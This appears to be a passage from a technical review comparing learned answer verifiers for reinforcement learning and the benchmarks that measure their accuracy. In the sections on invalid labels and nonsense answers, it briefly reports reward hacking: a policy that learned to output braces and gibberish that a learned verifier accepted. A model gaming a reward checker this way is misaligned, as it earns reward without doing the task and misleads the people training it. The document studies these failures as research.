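The two methods add 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points separately and 3.5 together, so their benefits overlap, although Liu and colleagues call them synergistic. Some of the gain may also come from having more examples, since the comparison has no run with the same amount of extra ordinary data.

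The error templates also have an advantage on VerifierBench because the team found the error patterns while annotating its data. The templates therefore prepare the verifier for the kinds of cases in the benchmark, even though no example appears in both the training and test sets. The ablation gives no figure for prompt variation, but Liu and colleagues report that CompassVerifier worked with an unfamiliar prompt that xVerify couldn't follow.

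### One reference answer, several examples

In one case published by Liu and colleagues, the question asks for f(g(f(g(f(8))))), where f(x) = √x and g(x) = x². The reference answer is 2√2. A model answered √8, which the team labelled correct because the two are equal and the question doesn't ask for a simplified answer. The other rows in this table show how the different methods handled the same reference answer.

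| Answer to judge | What changed | Label | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| √8 | Nothing, a real response | Correct | CompassVerifier's collected responses |
| 2*sqrt(2) | Plain text replaces LaTeX | Correct | xVerify's rewrites |
| The most appropriate answer is 2√2 | New answer sentence | Correct | xVerify's rewrites |
| 4/√2 | Rearranged formula | Correct | CompassVerifier's formula variants |
| 2.83 | Rounded value | Correct, if the teachers accept it | TinyV's rewrites |
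| √8 | The question now asks for the simplest form | Incorrect | CompassVerifier's error templates |
| A response that stops before the last step | Missing ending | Invalid | CompassVerifier's third label |

The second √8 example is a deliberate negative, built to be rejected. It has the same reference and answer as the first row but the opposite label, so the verifier has to use the question to get both right.

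The prompts used to rewrite answers for TinyV and xVerify ask only for equivalent answers. TinyV's negatives are therefore nearly all mistakes that a model made on its own, plus any failed rewrites that the teachers caught. xVerify also has negatives in which GPT-4o rewrote a wrong answer in another form. For example, if a response gives 10 dogs and the reference is 5, changing "10" to "ten" produces another wrong answer.

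Real mistakes are often far from the reference and easy to reject, but a few are much closer. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model asked to sort 17 words alphabetically made only one mistake, putting "octennial" before "ocean". A verifier that judges by overall similarity would probably accept this answer. Templates can produce many such near misses.

### What the verifier reads

Chen and colleagues' formula uses the question only during extraction, but their prompt gives xVerify the question along with the response and the reference, so xVerify can also use the question in the comparison. This is necessary for multiple-choice questions, where the reference might be "III" and the response "thematic map".

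TinyV and the general-verifier read only the extracted final answer, which greatly reduces the text they have to process. In Zheng and colleagues' test set, responses average 2,980 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reference answers average 25. But rules still extract the answer. TinyV gets whatever Prime Verifier found in the box, so it can't recover a correct answer that the model wrote elsewhere. In training, Ma and colleagues gave responses with no extractable answer a reward of −0.5.

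xVerify and CompassVerifier read the whole response and can recover such answers. In return, they have to decide which value the model meant as final. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to judge the answer a response settles on, and to mark the response incorrect if it never settles. Liu and colleagues' guidelines similarly accept a response that corrects an early mistake and reject one that abandons a correct answer.

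Responses can also be too long for the verifier. The xVerify models based on Google's Gemma 2 accept about 8,000 tokens at a time, while most of the others accept 128,000. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on inputs of up to 32,768 tokens.

### What the verifier writes

TinyV answers "True" or "False", and xVerify answers "Correct" or "Incorrect". A language model runs once for every token it writes, so a verifier that writes only a label finishes almost as soon as it has read the input. Zheng and colleagues recorded an average output of exactly one token for the 8-billion-parameter xVerify.

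TinyV's prompt also defines a false negative and has the model judge whether the answer is correct "despite appearing different" from the reference. This wording suits answers the rules have just rejected, but it might make TinyV more likely to accept answers if someone used it to judge all of them.

The general-verifier writes out its reasoning first. Ma and colleagues express this as

ŷ ~ P(y | q, g, s), with ŷ = (y_cot, separator, y_label)

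Here q is the question, g is the reference answer and s is the extracted answer that the verifier judges. The output ŷ consists of the reasoning y_cot, a separator and the label y_label. The model writes these in order, so the label can depend on the reasoning. For example, the verifier can compare the units of 4.9 J and 4.9 N·m before it writes the label.

CompassVerifier outputs one of three letters, which stand for correct, incorrect and invalid. Liu and colleagues added the third label partly because they expect invalid responses to encourage reward hacking. They found that general-purpose models often fail to detect repetition and missing endings, so they also used a string-matching script to find repetitive responses in their data.

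The guidelines also apply "invalid" to defective questions and references. The prompt, however, requires the verifier to treat the reference as always correct and offers "invalid" only for defects in the response, so a verifier that follows the prompt cannot report a bad reference.

CompassVerifier can also explain its verdicts, and some of its training data includes reasoning. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues asked it for only the verdict letter. When Zheng and colleagues ran it with its default prompt, the three model sizes averaged between 162 and 212 tokens per verdict.

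### The case for reasoning

Zheng and colleagues compared general-purpose models with and without written reasoning on two test sets built by other teams. Reasoning consistently made the verdicts more accurate. They attribute this to the many equivalent forms a scientific answer can take, since comparing them often requires a conversion or a few lines of algebra.

SCI-Verifier was trained in two stages. In the first, large models wrote judgements of the training examples, and a smaller model learned to imitate the ones that were useful and short. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the verifier wrote several judgements of each example and was rewarded when its verdict matched the label. A program can check this easily because there are only two possible verdicts.

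The reward also included a penalty for length, to keep the reasoning short. If |o| is the number of tokens in a judgement, the penalty is

- 0, if |o| is at most L_max
- −λ(|o| − L_max) / L_buffer, if |o| exceeds L_max by at most L_buffer
- −∞, if |o| is longer than that

The penalty therefore grows steadily from 0 to λ within the margin L_buffer. Taken literally, the infinite penalty would break the training algorithm, because it compares each reward with the average of its group. The actual program presumably uses a large finite number or discards the judgement.

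On Zheng and colleagues' own test set, the 8-billion-parameter SCI-Verifier was 86.3% accurate and wrote about 490 tokens per verdict. xVerify, at the same size, was 75.2% accurate with one token. Reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, wrote about 1,030 tokens per verdict and was only 74.5% accurate.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote 4,600 tokens per verdict and reached 75.6%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 110 tokens and reached 81.2%. SCI-Verifier's training must account for much of its lead, and its training examples came from the same process that produced the test.

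Other teams found little benefit from having a verifier reason before its verdict. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do this, its accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.0% on one test set and fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on another. The reasoning raised the cost of the first test by 54%.

Xu and colleagues trained a reasoning version of their verifier, TinyV-Think, on the analyses that the teachers wrote along with their labels. They then used TinyV and TinyV-Think as verifiers in reinforcement learning and compared the resulting policies on four maths benchmarks. The results were similar, but training took 53.7 hours with TinyV-Think and 18.7 hours with TinyV, so they chose TinyV.

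Xu and colleagues don't say which training these times are for. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 short examples should take a few hours at most on their eight GPUs, so the times are probably for training the policy. If so, waiting for written verdicts nearly tripled the length of the run.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Zheng and colleagues favoured test examples on which five language models had disagreed, whereas GPT-4o already judged over 96% of Chen and colleagues' examples correctly without reasoning, which left little to improve. The TinyV-Think experiment measured the policies rather than the verdicts, so its verdicts may have been more accurate than TinyV's without making a visible difference to the policy, at least on maths problems.

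### Size and cost

Developers want small verifiers because judging answers with GPT-4o is expensive at the scale of training. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge their 6,122 test examples without reasoning, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that rate, judging the 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote during training would have cost about $11,000, or about $17,000 with reasoning. The xVerify models took less than half a second per answer on one or two GPUs.

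Fine-tuning also takes fairly little compute. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV with two passes over 159,000 examples, and Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier with one pass over 96,832, both on eight A100 GPUs. Chen and colleagues used QLoRA, which compresses the base model, freezes its parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. They fine-tuned 14 models from five families this way, partly because a judge may favour answers from models related to it.

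On Chen and colleagues' main test set, verifier accuracy rose from 96.9% with 0.5 billion parameters to 97.5% with 7 billion, then stopped improving as the models grew larger. The researchers suspect that the larger models overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training data. On datasets that the verifiers hadn't seen in training, the 14-billion-parameter model did best, at 96.7%, compared with 95.5% for the smallest.

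CompassVerifier improved more with size, from 85.0% on VerifierBench with 3 billion parameters to 90.8% with 32 billion. VerifierBench's examples are harder because Liu and colleagues removed the ones that smaller models agreed on. A verifier with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters may be nearly as good as a large one for everyday answers, but the extra size seems to help with difficult equivalences.

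## Running a learned verifier after the rules

A rule-based checker is nearly always right when it accepts an answer and often wrong when it rejects one, so a learned verifier is most useful after a rejection. A hybrid verifier works like this:

1. The rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer.
2. If the checker accepts, the answer counts as correct and the learned verifier never runs.
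3. If the checker rejects, the learned verifier reads the answer and gives the final verdict.

Xu and colleagues run TinyV after Prime Verifier and call this "add-on" mode. Huang and colleagues tested about a dozen models as the second step after Math-Verify.

The learned verifier can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance. If a question asks for a simplified formula and the rules accept an unsimplified one, the hybrid accepts it too, even if its learned verifier would have rejected it.

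The alternative is to drop the comparison rules altogether. Ma and colleagues designed the general-verifier for this, so it judges every answer that their program can extract. An accepted answer doesn't always earn the full reward of 1. The reward falls by 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, up to a maximum deduction of 0.5. In one of their examples, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and the model answers with a full sentence naming both gases. The general-verifier accepts the sentence, but the length penalty would probably halve its reward.

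Liu and colleagues also designed CompassVerifier to work alone, because rules and prompts need adjusting for every task. In a hybrid, the rules would accept a broken response that contained a matching answer, so CompassVerifier couldn't label it "invalid".

### Combined recall and false positives

Let R be the recall of the rules, and let r be the learned verifier's recall on the correct answers that the rules rejected. The rules accept a share R of all correct answers and pass on the remaining 1 − R, of which the verifier accepts a share r. Therefore:

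combined recall = R + (1 − R)r

Wrong answers follow the same path. If the rules accept a share F of them, and the verifier accepts a share f of the rest, then:

combined false-positive rate = F + (1 − F)f

Adding a learned verifier after the rules can't lower recall or the false-positive rate. The rules' recall, R, usually leaves room for improvement. But their false-positive rate, F, is close to zero, so the verifier's errors make up much of the combined false-positive rate.

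On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of Huang and colleagues' four mathematics datasets, Math-Verify had a recall of 0.877. The general-verifier accepted 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The formula predicts a combined recall of 0.877 + 0.123 × 0.84 = 0.980, and Huang and colleagues measured 0.976.

The formula is exact for a fixed set of answers and verdicts, so the small gap must come from the measurements. The two tables these figures come from may use different runs or slightly different samples.

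r is measured only on rejected answers because the rules and the verifier tend to fail on the same difficult answers, so the verifier's recall is lower on those the rules reject. Over all correct answers, the general-verifier's recall was 0.958. Using that value for r would predict a hybrid recall of 0.995, or 5 missed correct answers in 1,000, but the hybrid actually missed 24.

Precision and recall also give the number of false positives. Out of 1,000 correct answers, Math-Verify accepts 877, and its 98.8% precision implies that it also accepts about 11 wrong answers. The hybrid accepts 976 correct answers at 98.0% precision, which implies about 20 wrong ones. The general-verifier therefore recovers 99 correct answers and accepts about 9 more wrong ones.

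The next table shows the same calculation for other models on Skywork-OR1. The first three had no special training as verifiers. Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier, starting from the model in the first row.

| Learned verifier | Precision / recall alone | Precision / recall as hybrid | Correct answers recovered per 1,000 | Wrong answers added per 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
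| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.948 / 0.721 | 0.954 / 0.903 | 26 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.979 / 0.880 | 0.971 / 0.904 | 27 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.967 / 0.882 | 0.976 / 0.919 | 42 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.955 / 0.867 | 0.959 / 0.933 | 56 | 29 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.975 / 0.887 | 0.976 / 0.919 | 42 | 12 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.989 / 0.925 | 0.989 / 0.958 | 81 | 0 |
| general-verifier | 0.980 / 0.958 | 0.980 / 0.976 | 99 | 9 |

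The last column is probably too low for the bottom three rows. The scores on rejected answers alone imply about 8 more false positives for each, or 17 for the general-verifier.

All seven models have higher recall in the hybrid than alone. The difference is largest for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which by itself rejects more than a quarter of all correct answers. Huang and colleagues say small models can overthink straightforward cases, and the rules settle those before they reach the model. Even in the hybrid, this model accepts more wrong answers on Skywork-OR1 than it recovers correct ones. It does better on DeepScaleR, the dataset Huang and colleagues mainly used for training, where it recovers 33 correct answers and accepts about 9 wrong ones.

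A hybrid's gain also depends on R, which varies with the subject and, as Xin found, with the checker's configuration. On WebInstruct-Verified, Math-Verify's recall was 0.47. If the general-verifier recovered 84% of the rejected correct answers there too, combined recall would rise to about 0.92, and the learned verifier would account for nearly half of the correct answers accepted.

### Scores on rejected answers

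Verifiers look much worse when tested only on answers that the rules have rejected. The 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify model was 96.9% accurate on the xVerify team's main test. Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.62 for a model of the same size on answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

| Learned verifier | Average precision / recall, four datasets | Precision / recall, Skywork-OR1 |
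|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.17 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.44 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.53 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.44 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.71 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.84 |

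A learned verifier that runs after the rules gets few easy matches, because the rules have already accepted them. When the reference is 12 and the model writes 12, almost any verifier will accept the answer, and cases like this raise its score on an ordinary test. Recognizing the correct answers that remain takes a conversion, some algebra or a careful reading of the question.

Most rejected answers are wrong. Random guessing should have a precision equal to the share of rejected answers that are correct, so the first row suggests that about one in six was correct. A verifier that rejected everything would be more than 80% accurate on such a test but recover no correct answers. A few mistaken acceptances also lower precision a lot when there are so few correct answers to accept.

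The same baseline gives a rough false-positive rate for the Skywork-OR1 hybrid. If 18% of the rejected answers were correct, there were about 570 wrong answers for every 1,000 correct ones. On that estimate, Math-Verify accepted 1.9% of the wrong answers, and the general-verifier accepted 1.7% of those that Math-Verify rejected. Adding the general-verifier therefore nearly doubled the false-positive rate, from 1.9% to 3.5%, but lowered precision by less than a percentage point.

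These numbers are noisy. Random guessing should find half of the correct answers, but on DeepScaleR it found only 30%, which suggests that the test contained few correct answers. Small differences between verifiers may be due to chance.

The comparison also favours the trained verifiers because they received the question, while the untrained models saw only the reference and the answer. In one example, an untrained DeepSeek model compared 45° with π/4. It read the answer as 45, guessed that this meant degrees because 45 degrees is a common angle, converted it to radians and accepted it. The guess was right, but the model couldn't check it against the question.

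### Running costs

Xu and colleagues report that TinyV lengthens a training step by 6%. Huang and colleagues report that training took 25.7% longer with their hybrid, which uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to recheck answers the rules rejected. Both verifiers have about 1.5 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

The main reason is probably that TinyV outputs a single label, while the DeepSeek model generates a chain of reasoning first. Xu and colleagues' comparison supports this, since their run took nearly three times as long with the reasoning version of TinyV.

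That is a far larger increase than 25.7%, so the rest of the setup must matter too. Huang and colleagues let the policy write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, while Xu and colleagues capped it at 3,072 or 4,096. When the policy takes longer to write its answers, the verifier accounts for a smaller share of the total time. Huang and colleagues also trained on 32 H100 GPUs instead of eight A100s, and they moved the verifier off the GPUs whenever it was idle. Other teams give the verifier its own GPUs or run it on a separate server, which avoids moving it back and forth but ties up hardware.

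A hybrid uses less compute than replacing the rules entirely, because the verifier only checks answers the rules reject. The saving is modest early in training, when most answers are wrong. In a run with xVerify-3B behind Math-Verify, the hybrid accepted 43% of answers at step 50 and 56% at step 550, near the end of the run. The rules can't have accepted more than the hybrid did, so at step 550 xVerify still had to check at least 44% of the answers, or about 3,600 of the 8,192 rollouts per step.

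Another method uses the verifier only to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that sends about 10% of the rules' rejections to a small verifier and adjusts the policy's updates to compensate for the estimated error rate. This needs far fewer verifier calls, but most of the wrongly rejected answers keep their reward of 0. The correction also assumes that the rules are equally likely to reject any correct answer, but in practice they fail much more often on some formats than on others.

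### Nonsense answers

The rules do not protect a hybrid from the learned verifier's false positives. If the policy answers with a single brace or a thousand random characters, the rules correctly reject the answer, but step 3 then sends it to the learned verifier. For answers like these, F is zero and the combined false-positive rate is f, the same as without the rules.

The value of f depends on which wrong answers the verifier sees. The estimate of 1.7% comes from ordinary mistakes by a capable model, and the rate on nonsense could be much higher. Huang and colleagues saw a policy learn to write braces and gibberish when R1-Distill-Verifier rechecked the rejected answers. TinyV's rate is unknown even for ordinary mistakes because its developers did not report one, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

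Requiring both the rules and the verifier to accept an answer would stop the verifier from passing wrong answers that the rules rejected, but it would also stop it from recovering correct ones. A better defence would be a checker that distinguishes answers that are definitely wrong from answers it can't match to the reference. Ordinary rule-based checkers return the same rejection for both.

### AutoVerifier

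In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published AutoVerifier, a system that makes this distinction. It runs small pieces of code in a fixed order. Each can accept an answer, reject it or abstain, and the first to accept or reject decides the verdict. A language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, judges the answer only if they all abstain.

Zhao and colleagues also used language models to write the code. They ran GPT-5.4-Mini on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped its recurring mistakes. For each group, GPT-5.5 drafted a "rule card" that states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain, with examples for and against. If ordinary code could do the comparison, GPT-5.5 turned the card into code. Otherwise, the card's advice went into GPT-5.4-Mini's prompt. The system adopted new code only if it added coverage and introduced no new errors on the 5,000 examples.

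After ten rounds, the code covered 63 kinds of behaviour. One rule accepts 6.79 for a reference of 6.79 Nm, but only if the question specifies the unit. Another preserves capitals when comparing identifiers, so it rejects an answer that confuses the corn genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr, which would be identical in lower case.

The criteria are also easier to change than a trained verifier's. Someone who doesn't want 85.71 to count as 600/7 could edit the tolerance and rerun the checks, but would have to retrain TinyV to change its convention.

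Zhao and colleagues tested AutoVerifier on VerifyBench, a harder version of VerifyBench, SCI-VerifyBench and VerifierBench. Its unweighted average accuracy across the four benchmarks was 93.05%. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 91.29% with the same prompt but no code, and the 32-billion-parameter CompassVerifier scored 89.37%. The code alone was enough to grade 32% of the 8,295 examples, and it corrected 149 of GPT-5.4-Mini's mistakes.

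Training would need a cheaper fallback than GPT-5.4-Mini. With Qwen3-4B as the fallback, the code raised macro accuracy from 89.31% to 91.62%, so a fairly small open model combined with this code did better than CompassVerifier-32B.

The code agreed with the benchmark labels in all 2,665 of its decisions, a surprisingly good result. A simpler set of exact-matching rules disagreed with the labels in about 4% of its 502 decisions. The labels aren't perfect, since Zhao and colleagues traced 53 of 80 remaining disagreements to ambiguous questions or annotation problems. They froze the code before the final scoring and found no copied test examples among the 5,000, but a benchmark published after the freeze would be a stronger test.

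The code rejected 989 wrong answers itself, so they couldn't fool the fallback language model. The rules for invalid or conflicting outputs contributed the most to accuracy, which fell by 0.43 percentage points without them. Rejecting wrong answers before they reach the model could make AutoVerifier safer than an ordinary hybrid in reinforcement learning, but Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy with it. Any nonsense that the code fails to recognise still goes to the model.

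## The benchmarks that test verifiers

A test item for a verifier consists of a question, a reference answer, a model's response, and a label marking the response as correct or incorrect. The verifier receives the first three, and its accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the label.

Despite its name, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues published with TinyV, tests policies rather than verifiers. It contains 250 questions whose answers are hard to verify. A policy answers the questions and a verifier grades the answers, but the resulting score measures the policy's performance and doesn't show whether the verifier graded correctly.

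Besides accuracy, most teams report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If TP is the number of correct answers accepted, FP the number of wrong answers accepted and FN the number of correct answers rejected, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula does not count wrong answers that a verifier correctly rejects, so F1 can be much lower than accuracy. On the text classification part of the VAR test set, Math-Verify accepted none of the correct answers, so its F1 was 0. Its accuracy was 29.7% because it rejected the wrong answers.

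The table below gives accuracy in percent. The third column is the percentage of responses labeled "correct", so a verifier that rejected everything would score 100 minus that figure. A dash means there is no comparable score.

| Test set | Items | Correct | Math-Verify | xVerify | CompassVerifier-32B | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR test set | 6,122 | about half | 65.9 | 97.5 (7B) | – | 97.0 (GPT-4o) |
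| VAR generalization set | 6,468 | about half | 55.5 | 96.4 (7B) | – | 96.2 (GPT-4o) |
| VerifyBench, May 2025 | 2,000 | 50% | 67.0 | 92.0 (8B) | 92.6 | 95.9 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| VerifyBench, July 2025 | 3,989 | 45% | – | 90.0 (8B) | – | 91.1 (Qwen3-14B) |
| VerifierBench, no reasoning | 2,817 | 39% | – | 80.8 (8B) | 90.8 | 81.1 (GPT-4.1) |
| VerifierBench, reasoning allowed | 2,817 | 39% | – | 78.0 (8B) | 89.9 | 91.8 (GPT-5) |
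| VerifyBench-Hard, May 2025 | 1,000 | 29% | 76.0 | 83.1 (8B) | 87.9 | 87.9 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 2,500 | about half | – | 75.2 (8B) | 78.0 | 84.9 (GPT-5) |
| Principia VerifyBench | 168 | 45% | 6.0 | – | – | 94.0 (o3) |

The benchmarks in the first four rows use responses that were not selected for being hard to judge. The others use responses on which existing judges disagreed, and most verifiers score lower on them.

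### Ordinary responses

Chen and colleagues built the VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning) dataset to train and test xVerify. Its test set draws on the same models and datasets as the training examples. Its generalization set uses seven other datasets and adds four models, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Both sets contain only questions with definite answers. In the test set, 38% of the items are mathematics, 27% multiple choice, 19% short answers and 16% classification, such as deciding which topic a news story belongs to.

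People reviewed all of GPT-4o's labels for both sets. But GPT-4o is also one of the judges xVerify is compared with, so any labelling mistakes the reviewers missed would favour GPT-4o, and also xVerify, which was trained mostly on GPT-4o's labels. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify scored 0.55 percentage points higher than GPT-4o with reasoning on the test set, a difference of about 34 responses. A gap that small could easily depend on a few labelling decisions.

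The high overall scores hide weaker results in mathematics. On the maths questions in the generalization set, the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify had an accuracy of 91.9% but an F1 of only 80.0%. These two figures are enough to work out how many correct answers it accepted. If e is the share of wrong verdicts, the correct answers accepted make up this share of all items:

TP share = F1 × e / (2(1 − F1))

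For this xVerify model, the calculation gives 0.80 × 0.081 / 0.40, so about 16% of the items were correct answers that it accepted. The same calculation for other verifiers puts the share of correct responses between 20% and 21.5%, so this model accepted between 75% and 81% of the correct answers. Its overall accuracy on the generalization set was 95.5%.

Math-Verify accepted only just over half of the correct answers to these questions, although Huang and colleagues measured its average recall in mathematics at 93%. Difficulty extracting the answers probably explains much of the difference, since only some of VAR's prompts specify how to present the answer.

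Two unrelated teams have published benchmarks called VerifyBench. The first, published in May 2025, comes mainly from Zhejiang University and Meituan, a Chinese technology company. Its builders took questions from 41 sources and sampled 2,000 for each of four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and free text. They had 22 models answer all 8,000 questions and used Llama-3.3-70B to provisionally judge whether the answers were correct.

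For each question, the builders then picked two responses that Llama had accepted and two that it had rejected. At least two people judged each response, and another settled any disagreement. The final set has 250 questions of each type, with one correct and one incorrect response per question. It excludes proofs and open-ended questions.

The set is balanced, so a verifier that rejected every answer would score 50%. Math-Verify reached 85.6% on numbers and 75.6% on expressions, but only 55.0% on multiple choice and 51.6% on free text. General-purpose models did slightly better than the specialised verifiers. For example, Qwen3-32B scored 95.8%, compared with 92.6% for CompassVerifier at the same size.

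The July 2025 *VerifyBench*, whose authors include researchers at Peking University and Ant Group, contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses or academic competitions. QwQ-32B wrote all the responses, which average 4,553 tokens, so the benchmark can't show how a verifier handles other models' styles. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels. Reviewers had already removed ambiguous or overly simple questions.

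This benchmark also reports recall, which shows a serious weakness of xVerify in mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted 85.5% of all correct responses but only 55.8% of those in mathematics. Physics seems to dominate the overall figure. The published percentages fit a total of 1,693 correct responses, 876 of them in physics, where xVerify accepted 92.7%. Qwen2.5-7B, which was not specially trained as a verifier, accepted 92.0% of the correct mathematics responses. It also accepted more wrong ones, so its accuracy in mathematics was 78.2%, slightly below xVerify's 81.6%.

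The recall figures for two other xVerify models, with 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, are swapped from one of the paper's results tables to another, probably because the rows are mixed up in one of them. The 8-billion-parameter model's recall is the same in both tables.

The general-verifier made the opposite kind of error. It accepted 93.0% of the correct responses, but its accuracy was only 79.0%, which implies that it also accepted roughly three in ten wrong responses, unless some of its errors were missing verdicts. Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest that it accepted about 1.7% of the wrong answers that Math-Verify had already rejected.

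The test conditions probably explain part of that difference. Ma and colleagues trained the general-verifier to read a short extracted answer, but in this test it had to read the whole response and received xVerify's prompt instead of its own. The score is a reason for caution about using the general-verifier this way, but it is weaker evidence of how well the verifier works on extracted answers with its own prompt.

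### Responses on which judges disagreed

Most ordinary responses are easy to judge, so they do little to distinguish good verifiers from very good ones. Several teams therefore kept only the responses on which existing judges disagreed. This makes a benchmark harder, but it also lowers the scores of the judges used to select the responses.

Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench mainly from the responses whose correctness was still in dispute after they had labelled CompassVerifier's training data. Three Qwen2.5 models had disagreed about whether these responses were correct (or, for three maths datasets, had disagreed with Math-Verify), and DeepSeek-V3 had then given different verdicts under different prompts. Human annotators decided the final labels, and the team removed near-duplicates among the wrong responses.

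The final set has 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid responses, and the invalid ones count as incorrect in the main results. General reasoning puzzles make up 41% of the items and mathematics 32%. Only three items come from AIME, whose whole-number answers would be easy to verify.

The way the items were selected limits the Qwen models' scores. If three judges never all agree on a yes-or-no question, at most two can be right each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 67%. The limit is only approximate here, because some maths items qualified through Math-Verify's disagreement and the final test may have used different prompts. The three models averaged 59.7%, below that limit. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.9%, less than it would have scored by rejecting every answer, but 83.5% on the July 2025 VerifyBench.

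DeepSeek-V3, which scored 79.1%, had a similar disadvantage because the test set favours responses on which its verdict was unstable. CompassVerifier's lead over these four models is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on ordinary responses. The comparison with GPT-4.1, which scored 81.1%, is more informative because GPT-4.1 was not used to select the responses.

The May 2025 VerifyBench used a similar method for its hard part, VerifyBench-Hard. Five language models judged about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models. VerifyBench kept only the responses on which the verdicts split three to two and sampled 2,000 of them. People labeled these in the same way as the ordinary set, and 1,000 remained after unsuitable items were excluded.

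With a three-to-two split, the average accuracy of the five judges can't exceed 60%. When the team tested the same five models on the finished benchmark, they averaged 60.6%, so at least a few verdicts must have changed between the two runs. The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score on VerifyBench-Hard, but its results table contains scores up to 87.9%.

Math-Verify scored 76.0% on the hard part, 9 points more than on the ordinary part and 3.4 points more than GPT-4o. This doesn't show that it handles difficult answers well, because 709 of the 1,000 responses in the hard part are wrong, which favors strict checkers over lenient ones. Rejecting everything would score 70.9%, and Math-Verify rejects most answers it can't parse. The share of wrong responses is high because the larger judges tended to accept wrong answers.

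For SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues collected over 100,000 responses from eight models and kept those on which five language models disagreed. They also rewrote reference answers in ways typical of each subject. The test set covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science, and each subject has 500 items, made up of 350 real responses and 150 rewrites. At least two experts labelled each item, and the team used only items on which the experts agreed.

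The team also prioritized items where the experts disagreed with the language models. This selects for mistakes that language models share, so even a model not used in the selection will probably score lower than it would on a random sample. GPT-5 scored 84.9% overall, but below 50% in mathematics and physics in a separate test on equivalent answers. xVerify did worst in physics, with 55.6%. The team's own SCI-Verifier had the highest overall score, 86.3%.

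Principia VerifyBench, published in March 2026, goes furthest in selecting answers on which verifiers disagree. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues built it in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* to test whether they could trust OpenAI's o3 to grade answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They had two gpt-oss models answer such questions and sampled 200 answers on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3.

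Eight people labelled the answers, two to each answer. The researchers dropped answers whose two labels differed, which left 168, of which 75 were equivalent to the reference and 93 were not. o3 was right on 158 of them (94.05%). Math-Verify disagreed with o3 on every answer, so it was right only on the ten that o3 got wrong (5.95%).

These two scores measure how often each judge was right when the two disagreed, not how often each is wrong overall. If the judges agreed on 95% of all answers and were right whenever they agreed, Math-Verify's overall accuracy would still be over 95%. The result is still a good reason to prefer o3 for this kind of answer, and Aggarwal and colleagues use o3 as the judge for their main benchmark.

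Math-Verify also produced many false positives on this set. It was right on only ten items, so it must have accepted at least 83 of the 93 answers that were not equivalent. Huang and colleagues found almost no such errors in ordinary mathematics. The sample can't be used to estimate how common they are among matrices and piecewise functions, but it shows that a rule-based checker's acceptances are not always reliable when the answers are complicated.

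### Why xVerify's score falls from 97% to 81%

All the xVerify models score above 95% on VAR, but the 8-billion-parameter version reaches only 80.8% accuracy and 70.4% F1 on VerifierBench. Question type accounts for much of the difference. On VerifierBench's multiple-choice items, the same model reaches 92.6% accuracy and 94.0% F1. Its F1 is 36.3% for numbers, 35.3% for sequences, 28.1% for short text and 24.8% for formulas.

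VAR also contains numbers and short text, and xVerify does well on them, but most of those items are easy matches. VerifierBench removed easy matches, so its remaining items require a verifier to do a conversion, check a long list or interpret the question.

The published accuracy and F1 for each subject also show what kinds of errors xVerify makes. Applying the formula for the TP share to each subject and adding the results gives these approximate rates for all of VerifierBench.

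| Verifier | Correct responses accepted | Wrong or invalid responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 60% | 8% |
| xVerify-8B | 62% | 11% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87% | 13% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90% | 10% |

xVerify's main problem here is false negatives. It rejected nearly two in five correct responses, so on difficult answers it repeats the fault that learned verifiers are meant to repair. CompassVerifier-7B does much better on recall but accepts slightly more wrong responses. The largest CompassVerifier accepts about as many wrong ones as xVerify while recovering far more correct ones.

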